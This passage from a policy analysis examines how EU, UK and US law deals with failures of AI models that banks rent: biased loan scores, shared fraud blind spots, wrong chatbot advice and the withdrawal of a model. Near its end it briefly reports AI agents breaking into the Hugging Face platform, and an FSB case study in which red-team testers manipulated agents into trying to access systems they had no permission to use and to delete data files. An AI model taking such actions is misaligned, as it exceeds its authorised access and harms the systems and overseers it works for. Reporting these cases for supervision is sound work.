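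The best recent evidence on bias comes from *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models on 8,373 real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model saw every application twice, with the same finances but a different neighbourhood. One neighbourhood had many black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other was mostly white, in the same metropolitan area and with a similar income level. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was mostly white. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap anywhere. A version of Llama tuned for finance still had gaps in 13 of the 15 combinations of state and group. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up narrowed the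 gap in some conditions and widened it in others.

These models are much weaker than the ones a large bank would rent, and the prompt included the share of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out. But a lender that switched from Mistral to Llama and kept the same prompt would have introduced a large racial gap.

Older kinds of model have the same problem. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender and found that its conventional model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for black borrowers. They also showed that the lender could correct the errors by adding race and gender to the model, although fair-lending law keeps both out of such models. That lender could at least change its model's inputs and retrain it, whereas the example bank can only change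 the inputs.

The bank is best placed to notice that an update has changed its lending decisions, because the refused woman sees only her own refusal and the maker may not know which requests are loan applications. But a small shift is hard to see in one bank's figures. Say the bank normally approves 60% of part-time applicants and gets 400 such applications a month. The monthly rate then varies by about 2.4 percentage points through chance alone (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400). If the update pushed approvals down to 57%, nobody would be alarmed, because a fall that large happens by chance in about one month in nine. If five banks of the same size pooled their figures, the chance variation would shrink to 1.1 points, and such a fall would happen by chance about once in 300 months. Running old applications through both versions of the model would show the change much more clearly, but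 the bank would do that only if it knew that the version had changed.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a bank with reason to think that a high-risk tool endangers people's rights must suspend it and tell the market surveillance authority. In Germany, BaFin can order the bank to correct the tool or take it out of use, giving it at most 15 working days. The data protection authority can also ban the processing.

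Probably nobody could order the maker to fix a model that treats borrowers unfairly. The bank could complain to the AI Office, since Article 89 of the AI Act gives that right to companies that build on a model. The AI Office can even take a model off the market, but the Act doesn't require a general-purpose model to be fair to borrowers, so the office would have no rule to enforce.

The bank would pay compensation under the GDPR or under EU equality law, which covers sex discrimination in services such as loans. The sums are small. If the woman borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for five years at 7% instead of 5%, the refusal cost her about €560. Few people would sue over that, though consumer organisations can bring collective claims for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act.

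### Several banks miss the same fraud

Now suppose fraudsters pose as landlords and ask for a deposit. They learn that the model, which five banks use to sort their queues, ranks first payments to a new landlord as harmless. These payments therefore go to the bottom of each queue, which staff never reach.

Banks that use the same model are exposed to the same faults, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even separately developed models may share weaknesses. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that one vendor's update could shift fraud decisions across much of the industry, but this rests on a theoretical model, not a recorded event. It is also unclear how many banks use the same model for the same job. Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its Claude models, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY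 Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). The article's example is Barclays, which runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, but a bad email summary is much less serious than a gap in fraud checks.

Would it help if the banks rented different models? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who work at the bank Capital One and Columbia University, set out the arithmetic. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

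p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, 0 if they are unrelated. Apply this to fraud, and let each model miss 10% of fraudulent payments. With unrelated mistakes, both would miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. Two banks with the very same model, prompt and data would both miss the full 10%.

Using a different model helps, but less than one might hope. In tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as who made it.

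Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Neither paper tested fraud detection, where each bank's own data and software would make the results differ more.

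**Who could notice.** Each bank would see its losses rise as customers complained, and might reasonably blame cleverer criminals. Banks report fraud totals to national authorities, which pass them on to the EBA and the ECB, but the totals are sorted by type of payment and don't identify the model behind a fraud queue. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a simple test that feeds several fraud-detection tools the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud, to see whether they all miss the same ones. A bank can run this test on its own tools but not on its competitors'.

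The ECB and national bank supervisors can tell each bank to strengthen its fraud controls, but they can't order the model's maker to fix a flaw that makes it miss fraud. BaFin's powers over loan scores don't apply, because fraud detection isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Office checks whether a model helps attackers, not whether it overlooks fraud.

Under EU payment law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The deposit victims made their payments themselves, and current EU law gives them no general right to a refund. In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on new rules that extend refunds to some people whom fraudsters trick into paying, mainly those deceived by someone posing as their bank. The deposit victims paid false landlords, so many of them could still bear the loss.

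### The chatbot gives wrong advice

A customer tells the chatbot that she has €40,000 for a house deposit and will need it next year. It answers that a long-dated bond fund is about as safe as a savings account, so she puts the money in the fund. Interest rates rise, the fund falls by 12%, and she loses €4,800.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time* (Randall, 2026) reports research in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. A bank's chatbot should do better, because the bank can give it approved documents and bar it from certain topics.

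This failure is easier to notice than the others. The customer sees the loss, the bank should have the conversation on record, and a conduct supervisor can test the chatbot by asking it questions. The supervisor can order the bank to correct the chatbot or switch it off. Nobody could order the model's maker to act, but that hardly matters, because the bank can limit the chatbot to approved answers and pass questions about personal circumstances to its staff without knowing why the model got bonds wrong.

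She would claim against the bank, and her claim would be much stronger if the answer counts as personal advice. EU investment law leaves compensation for unsuitable advice mostly to national law. German courts have long accepted that a bank can enter into an advice contract simply by answering a customer's question about an investment. Blaming the software is unlikely to protect the bank. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making companies pay for such errors.

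### The maker withdraws the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models on national security grounds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that evening that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models kept working, and access returned on 1 July.

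The two models were three days old, so it's unlikely that any bank was already using them for lending. The speed of the order should still worry banks, because a similar order could apply to a model they have used for two years. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a stricter filter against cyberattacks. The filter flags more harmless coding requests than before, sends whatever it blocks to an older model and notifies the user. A loan-scoring tool would probably never trigger it, but a bank's security team might.

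*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that banks outside the US had begun to spread their business across more suppliers, and that some European regulators had reportedly raised concerns about concentration privately. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, urged European states to treat such dependence as a priority. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome of the standoff as a "fragile truce" between the company and the government.

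Access can also end because of licensing terms. In June, JPMorgan took Claude off its list of approved tools for staff in Hong Kong for that reason, according to a Financial Times report cited in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026).

When a model is withdrawn, everyone notices at once. The ECB can require the example bank to have a tested fallback, and DORA requires the bank to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical function. Under DORA, the contract must also require the maker to keep serving the bank for a transition period. This would help if the maker dropped the model for commercial reasons, but a contract can't override a government order, and no European authority could have told Anthropic to ignore one from Washington. Customers who waited two weeks longer for a loan decision would probably get no compensation.

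### Where Britain and the United States differ

| Failure | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Loan scores turn against one group | The FCA can order the bank to compensate customers, and refused applicants can sue it under the Equality Act | Applicants can sue the bank for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages each |
| Several banks miss the same fraud | Banks must also refund most people whom fraudsters trick into paying, up to £85,000 a claim; the sending and receiving banks split the cost | Banks refund electronic payments that the customer didn't authorise, but usually not payments that a fraudster tricked the customer into making |
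| Wrong advice | The Financial Ombudsman Service can order the bank to pay, and complaining is free | The customer usually has to sue or, with a brokerage account, go to arbitration |
| Sudden withdrawal | The regulators could examine the maker's plans for an orderly exit, but only if the Treasury had designated it | The banking agencies could examine the maker if its service falls under the Bank Service Company Act |

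The British rule on fraud also gives British banks more reason than euro-area banks to look for a shared blind spot. A British bank reimburses most of the false landlord's victims, so it will want to know quickly why the model rated their payments as harmless. A bank in the euro area may lose little if it finds out late.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act directly against a model maker over bias, but only in a narrow case. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, over claims that its product was free of racial and gender bias. It could do the same if a model maker falsely advertised its model as unbiased in lending, but not if the maker had made no claims about lending.

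### Can the bank, or the customer, recover from the maker?

The bank could try to recover its losses from the maker under their contract. According to the American Banker opinion article on the new model guidance, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, though a large bank may negotiate better terms. Suppose the example bank pays €2 million a year for its model, and 4,000 customers lose €4,800 each on the chatbot's bond advice. The bank owes €19.2 million and can recover at most €2 million under such a cap, and only if it can show that the maker broke the contract. It may not be able to, because makers generally don't promise correct answers. German courts can strike down unfair liability limits even between two companies, but the contract may choose another country's law.

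Insurance may not cover a model failure either. American Banker reports that since January 2026, standard wording in the US has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

The customer has no contract with the model's maker, so she would need a law that lets her sue it directly. The newest candidate is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national rules. The directive itself, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product. A general-purpose model inside a bank's tool looks very much like a component.

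But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Article 6 limits it to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, and the preamble adds that pure economic loss and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. The refused loan, the stolen deposit and the loss on the bond fund are therefore not covered. A customer who fell clinically ill after losing her savings might have a claim if she could prove that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness. If the same model gave a wrong reading inside a medical device and a patient was hurt, the maker could be liable. Product liability in Britain and the US has much the same limits.

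The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases let them presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

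The withdrawal probably hurt customers in these four failures less than it seems. The proposal would have eased the burden of proof in claims that national law already allowed, but it created no new ones. The woman who was refused credit would still have had to show that the maker broke a duty meant to protect her, and the AI Act doesn't require makers to ensure fair lending. Her claims against the bank would have been easier to prove, but they were already her strongest. The deposit victims and the house buyer wouldn't have gained much, because neither the fraud queue nor the chatbot is high-risk.

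### The argument that there is no gap

On one view, none of this shows a gap in the law. Customers have one company to complain to, the bank, which chose the model, profits from it and has the capital to compensate them. If the model's maker shared responsibility, the two companies would spend years blaming each other while customers waited, and the bank would have less reason to test the model.

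Banks have also relied for decades on products they can't change, such as credit agencies' scores and other companies' accounting software. Supervisors never let a bank blame the credit agency for its bad loans, and banks learned to check the scores against their own records. A bank is free to score loans with its own decision tree instead of a vendor's language model. It can also download an open model and use a fixed version of it, or keep the vendor's model out of important decisions.

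*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing AI agents, argues that a bank's ordinary procedures for approving changes would miss a new version of a model because the release happens outside the bank. The framework therefore requires the bank to suspend any agent that uses the model whenever a new version is released, until the agent passes its tests again. It allows no exceptions for the two highest risk levels, and argues that a bank can't afford the model if it finds this process too expensive.

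### The argument that responsibility without control is the gap

Opponents accept that the bank should pay its customers, but they object that making one party responsible improves matters only if that party can see and repair the fault. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argued that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they didn't design and have no real insight into. When a rented model goes wrong, a bank can stop using it, rewrite the prompt or change its threshold, but none of these fixes the fault in the model.

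Testing from the outside has limits as well. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) looked for bias in mortgage decisions both in a model's answers and in its internals, which a bank renting a closed model can't access. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that reliably predicted which answers would get worse after an update, so a bank can't rely on one to choose which cases to retest.

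Many banks also rent AI models from the same few makers. ECB researchers found that relying on a few AI suppliers may make the financial system's operations more fragile, according to Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services*. The rule that each bank answers for its own tools doesn't make anyone responsible for examining all the banks' tools together.

When a model fails, the customer it wrongly refuses is affected most directly. A wrong refusal at one bank does her limited harm as long as another bank judges her differently. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, where 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' judgements had been unrelated. Lenders don't work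 to a fixed quota and they look at repayment records, so the 20% figure wouldn't carry over to loans, but similar judgements across banks could still leave some customers refused everywhere.

Finally, the liability cap weakens the maker's reason to prevent the fault. The maker could still lose customers, but if its terms limit each bank's claim to a year's fees, it will spend more on preventing faults that all its customers notice than on those that affect part-time workers in one country.

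### Which argument survives the four failures?

The first argument is right about the chatbot's bond advice, which is the easiest case. The bank can see the error, correct it without the maker's help and compensate the customer. A duty on the maker would add little, because the maker couldn't know that this customer needed her money in a year.

The argument mostly holds for a withdrawal too. A bank with a tested fallback can carry on, and reports of banks seeking more suppliers suggest that the prospect of bearing the cost is already changing their behavior. The argument weakens if fifty banks lose the same model on the same evening and all turn to the same alternative, which may not have the capacity. Supervisors could miss this risk by checking each bank's plan separately, since every plan could be sound on its own.

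For the biased update, the answer depends on whether the bank knows that the model has changed. If the maker announces the new version and keeps the old one running, the bank can compare the two on past applications, and if it doesn't, the failure is its own. If the maker doesn't announce the change, the bank is responsible for something it had no practical way to detect for months. Supporters of the first argument reply that a bank that can't know when its model changes shouldn't lend with it. That would rule out most rented models for lending unless makers could prove that a dated version stays fixed, and it wouldn't help the people the tool had already refused.

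The first argument fails in the case of the shared fraud. Suppose each bank's old software missed 15% of fraud and the rented model misses 10%. Each bank was right to switch, and a supervisor looking only at that bank's tests would have approved. But the old tools missed different frauds at different banks, so a criminal who found a weakness at one bank had to start again at the next. Now all five banks have the same weakness, and the false landlord can exploit it at each of them until someone compares their losses. No bank has broken a rule or chosen carelessly, so holding each bank responsible for its own choice doesn't correct anything.

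## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

Holding each bank responsible for the tools it uses leaves two problems. No authority compares banks that use the same outside model, and hardly anyone can make the model's maker announce a change or fix a fault. Politicians, officials, lawyers and industry groups have suggested five main kinds of remedy, and parts of each are already law.

| Proposal | Already law | Under consultation | Only an idea |
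|---|---|---|---|
| Designate model makers as critical suppliers | The power to designate them, in the EU and UK | How British regulators recover their costs | Making a designated maker answer for the quality of its model's output |
| Test a model once for all banks | Shared audits of a supplier, in the EU | Nothing yet | A certificate that a model is fit for lending |
| Put the bank supervisor in sole charge | Financial supervisors check banks' high-risk systems, in the EU from December 2027 | Nothing yet | Sole charge of all AI in a bank |
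| Form joint teams of AI and financial authorities | Joint investigations of some high-risk systems, in the EU from December 2027 | Nothing yet | A permanent team for each widely used model |
| Rely on existing bank examination | Examiners' general powers | New American guidance on banks' suppliers | Nothing more is needed |

### Designating the makers

Britain and the EU could each designate AI developers without a new law. Britain's Treasury Committee and EU officials working on DORA have both raised the possibility.

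The European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), a non-binding resolution, supports the reasoning behind designation but does not call for designation itself. Most financial firms depend on a few technology companies to host and develop their models, and the Parliament thought this could weaken the firms in contract negotiations. A bank that pays a model's maker €2 million a year can't force it to keep an old version running, but an overseer concerned with hundreds of banks might persuade it to.

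The Parliament also asked the Commission and the European Supervisory Authorities to assess whether DORA's exit plans and transition periods can work for models that run on a supplier's infrastructure. A bank can take its records when it leaves a data centre, but it can't take the weights of a rented model, and usually can't take a version it paid to fine-tune either. A transition period does little more than give the bank time to test a replacement.

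Resilience oversight would reveal very little about the quality of a model's decisions, but it could help indirectly. An overseer could ask a designated maker which financial firms use each version of its model, and ask cloud vendors the same about customers who rent the model through them. If supervisors learned that five banks use the same model, for example, they could compare those banks' fraud losses. They would still have to ask each bank what it uses the model for.

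Designation could also make the dependence worse. Banks might take it as an endorsement and move to the makers on the list. British rules forbid a designated supplier to suggest that the regulators have endorsed it, but banks could still draw that conclusion themselves. DORA also makes designated suppliers pay for their oversight, a cost that large makers can spread over more customers than small ones can.

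Lawmakers could extend the oversight from resilience to the quality of the model's output. The overseers would then in effect be testing the model, and would need a standard for judging loan scores, staff who understand lending, and repayment records, which only the banks have.

### One test for all the banks

British regulators held roundtables on AI with financial firms in late 2025. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), a digest of the official summary, lists minimum standards for outside AI providers among the Bank of England's recommendations, although the idea may have come from the firms. In a more ambitious version, a public body or an accredited auditor would test each new release of a model, and every bank could use the result.

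A maker that refuses to show its training records to each bank might show them to one shared tester under a strict confidentiality agreement. The tester could also save banks a good deal of money. Suppose checking a new version costs a bank €100,000, forty banks use the model, and the maker releases three versions a year. Together the banks would spend €12 million a year. A shared test costing €1 million per version would come to €3 million a year.

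The saving depends on banks doing less of the checking themselves. If each bank still spent half as much as before, the total would be €9 million, and the saving would fall from €9 million to €3 million. Supervisors would want the banks to keep checking, but the banks would want to stop.

Credit ratings are a precedent for certifying models. Before the 2008 crisis, many investors bought mortgage securities largely because rating agencies had given them top marks, and banking rules themselves referred to the ratings. In 2010 the FSB urged authorities to remove such references where possible and told firms to make their own credit assessments. Banks could come to rely on a certificate for models in the same way. They would also have a reason to choose the certified models, so more of them could be exposed to the same weaknesses.

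A general test also wouldn't predict much about lending. Loan scores depend on the bank's prompt, the documents it sends and its applicants, none of which the tester would have. Even a test built for lending can miss poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose the tester runs 10,000 past loans through a model and requires 90% accuracy. The model gets 91% right among the 9,500 full-time workers and 71% right among the 500 part-time workers. It passes, because 9,000 of its answers are correct. The tester could set a separate minimum for part-time workers, but somebody has to think of each group beforehand.

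Model makers also release new versions faster than certifiers usually work. A bank that uses a model to score loans can validate a dated version on past loans before launch, but the result expires when the maker changes the version, and so would a certificate. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, argued that traditional validation before launch is nearly impossible for generative AI tools, since vendors update them continuously and staff use them in ways nobody planned. That goes too far for a loan-scoring tool, which has one fixed use.

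EU law already lets banks share some of the work of checking suppliers. Under DORA's detailed rules, banks can audit a supplier jointly and use certificates from outside auditors, but for critical functions they may not rely on certificates alone over time. If the same rule applied to models, banks would keep some of the saving from sharing, but each would have to test its own use of the model.

Regular monitoring may be more useful than a certificate. A public body could send the same thousand invented loan applications to each widely used model every week, repeat them often enough to average out random variation, and warn banks when the scores change. This would reveal many unannounced updates within days at little cost. A bank that got a warning would still have to check whether its own scores were right. The AI Office can already run its own tests on a model, but only to check that the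 maker complies with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks.

### One supervisor for everything in the bank

The law firm CMS has argued that central banks should regulate how banks use AI. The EU's default for high-risk systems gives bank supervisors part of that role. The European Parliament's resolution supported this default but noted that other authorities would supervise systems that aren't high-risk. Putting the bank supervisor in sole charge would end this split and bring the bank's hiring software under the same authority.

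Putting one authority in sole charge would also reduce the need to pass information between authorities, since one institution would already hold it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore comes close to having sole charge.

It would be harder to arrange in the euro area. The EU treaties let governments give the ECB tasks in prudential supervision, which hardly covers job applicants' rights, so a national authority would have to do that job while the ECB kept supervising large banks' soundness. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires an independent authority to enforce data protection, so the bank would still have at least three supervisors, one fewer than some banks have now.

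Bank supervisors may not know enough about AI to supervise these models well. The Parliament pointed to their lack of AI expertise and of adequate tools for assessing advanced machine learning and generative models. If every EU country gave the job to its financial supervisor, 27 authorities would compete with banks and AI companies for the same specialists. The usual reply is that a bank supervisor can hire AI specialists more easily than an AI regulator can learn banking. This is persuasive for loan scores, where knowing how borrowers default matters more than knowing how a model works, but much less so for faults that start in training.

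Other industries would have reason to complain too. Suppose a bank and a car maker buy the same software for ranking job applicants. If the bank's supervisor accepted it and the general authority rejected it, an applicant's protection would depend on which company she applied to. The same could happen with credit scoring, which shops and telephone companies also use. The Parliament has already worried that supervisors' differing interpretations could fragment the single market, and under this proposal interpretations could also differ between industries.

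The proposal also does nothing about the maker. Whoever is in sole charge of the bank still can't order anyone to retrain the model.

### A college for each model

Supervisors of cross-border banks already work in groups called colleges, which the EU made compulsory after the 2008 crisis. The supervisor of the parent bank chairs the college, the supervisors of its foreign subsidiaries attend, and together they try to agree on how much capital the group and each subsidiary need. The EBA can mediate if they don't agree.

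A supervisory college for a model could bring together the AI Office, the ECB and the national authorities that check banks' AI systems. The AI Office would know about the model, and the others would know what happened to loans and fraud losses after an update. Of the five proposals, this fits the shared fraud case best, because members could share this information and find problems that none of them would notice alone.

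Several groups want more cooperation without asking for a new institution. In its resolution, the Parliament encouraged supervisors to coordinate more closely and exchange more information so that they don't claim the same responsibilities. The EBA has similar plans. TheCityUK, which represents Britain's financial industry, wants regulators in different countries to share what they learn about how firms use AI.

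Article 74(11) of the AI Act already lets market surveillance authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations, with the AI Office coordinating. But it covers only categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states, so an investigation could cover loan scores but not fraud queues. Investigations would also start after the harm, whereas a college meets regularly.

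A college would have little to discuss if its members couldn't share confidential findings, and the ECB still has no legal gateway for sharing them with market surveillance authorities. The ECB has already drafted the text for one, so the obstacle is political rather than technical. A gateway limited to high-risk systems would not cover the fraud queue.

The size of the college is a harder problem. A bank's college includes the countries where the bank operates, but banks in every country may use a popular model. A model's college would have 56 members if it included the AI Office, the ECB, and one financial supervisor and one data protection authority from each member state. A smaller core team could do the work and report to the rest, but some countries would then have to trust others' judgement.

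Colleges also work best when their members want the same thing. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities had cooperated for years over Fortis, a large bank in all three countries, but in the autumn of 2008 their governments broke it up along national lines. Members of a model's college might disagree similarly if, say, the maker were one country's most valuable technology company. If no member could make the final decision, the bank and its customers could wait a long time for one.

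Britain has had a looser arrangement since 2021, in which the FCA and the data protection, communications and competition regulators run joint projects through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum is cheap, but it has no powers of its own, and the PRA isn't a member.

### Leaving it to bank examiners

Some current and former American officials, including former Philadelphia Fed president Harker, think examiners can oversee banks' AI with the tools they already have. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who wants lighter oversight of low-risk AI, also thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

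Much of the industry agrees. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, told the FSB in July that the FSB's sound practices shouldn't create prescriptive supervisory expectations. It also wanted the FSB to make clear that firms could use their existing procedures for managing models, suppliers and cybersecurity. TheCityUK sees no need for hard global rules on AI at present.

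Lobbyists support this approach, but the case for it is stronger than that suggests. New rules take years, and the EU has already had to postpone its rules on credit scoring. General powers apply even to a model released last week, and they let an examiner ask far more of one bank than of another. In the cases of the chatbot's bond advice and the withdrawn model, the bank can protect its customers without any change in the maker's duties. The American Banker article added that caution carries its own risk, since a bank has fewer tools against attackers if slow validation rules keep it from deploying defensive AI.

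According to the official summary of its resolution, the European Parliament came to a similar view by 426 votes to 182, with 39 abstentions. It considered financial services law mainly sufficient for AI in its current form and believed more legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. It asked the Commission for practical guidance on existing law instead. But it said that relying on current law requires continuous supervisory attention, effective enforcement and a clear allocation of responsibility, particularly when banks outsource AI.

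American policy doesn't fully meet those conditions. The agencies have raised the threshold for criticising banks, and Elizabeth Warren wants them to lower it again because of the risks from AI. Lighter supervision of low-risk uses is reasonable, but it depends on examiners being free to press banks hard on high-risk ones.

Examining banks one by one also misses faults they share. The Federal Reserve already reviews several large banks on the same subject at the same time. It could ask them all which model and version each important tool uses, and how the tool's results changed after the last update. This would require no new law or rule. Anand and colleagues reported in October that regulators were paying more attention to banks' dependence on outside technology providers, and that some jurisdictions may need more formal guidance.

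State attorneys general want Congress to go much further. A bipartisan group of 26 wrote to it in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the Hugging Face platform. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), they said any federal law on AI must include:

- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts and backed by consistent benchmarks
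- a uniform government response to incidents, with public findings
- safety infrastructure, and experienced people who make critical safety decisions free from the pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no pre-emption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones

The attorneys general warned of a potential threat to the financial system, but their demands address dangerous AI in general, not whether a model judges borrowers well. The second and fifth demands could still matter to bank customers. If "incident" covered a faulty update as well as a break-in, a bank could learn from the government's findings that its model had changed. State enforcement would give rejected loan applicants another authority to turn to if federal agencies did not act. Congress has not passed such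 a law, and its record on state AI laws shows that pre-emption is hard to settle.

### What international bodies recommend

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all twelve practices. Four cover governance, and the other eight cover particular AI uses, from the first risk assessment to managing suppliers. After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk. One of its case studies describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to access systems they had no permission to use, including one agent that tried to delete data files.

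Four of the practices apply directly to the example bank's rented model. A firm should choose technology that suits the task and its risks, and should favour explainable models where appropriate, which for loan scores might mean going back to decision trees. It should keep testing how well its systems perform, and manage its dependence on outside providers, including how concentrated the supply chain is. A bank that did all this would probably catch a bad update sooner, but it still wouldn't know what was happening in other banks' fraud queues.

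The practices are voluntary. When the Financial Stability Board (2026) put them out for consultation in June, it said it did not intend them as an international standard. It also said it had not developed them for the recent risks from frontier models, though some of the practices would help with those risks. Bowman chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work, and Ho Hern Shin of the MAS led its group on AI. The Federal Reserve has left generative AI out of its model guidance, while the MAS has proposed guidelines that include it. Both can accept the FSB's text, which suggests that it leaves a lot open.

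The Basel Committee (2025), which sets global standards for banks, dealt with suppliers more directly in December 2025, when it published principles on third-party risk as a common baseline for banks and supervisors. According to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason, the principles replace a 2005 paper on outsourcing, and nine of the twelve are for banks and three for supervisors. Under those three, supervisors should make supplier risk part of their regular assessment of each bank, look for systemic risks where many banks depend on the same suppliers, and coordinate across sectors and borders.

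The Basel Committee's principles for supervisors describe almost exactly what was missing in the fraud case, but they cover suppliers of every kind and don't include recording which model a bank uses. Like all the Committee's work, they have no legal force until national authorities apply them. On AI models specifically, the Committee has only noted, in May 2026, that malicious use of frontier models may change the speed and scale of cyber incidents. In June, when it published a report on how banks manage technology risk, it said it would continue to monitor AI models and their implications for banks' cybersecurity.
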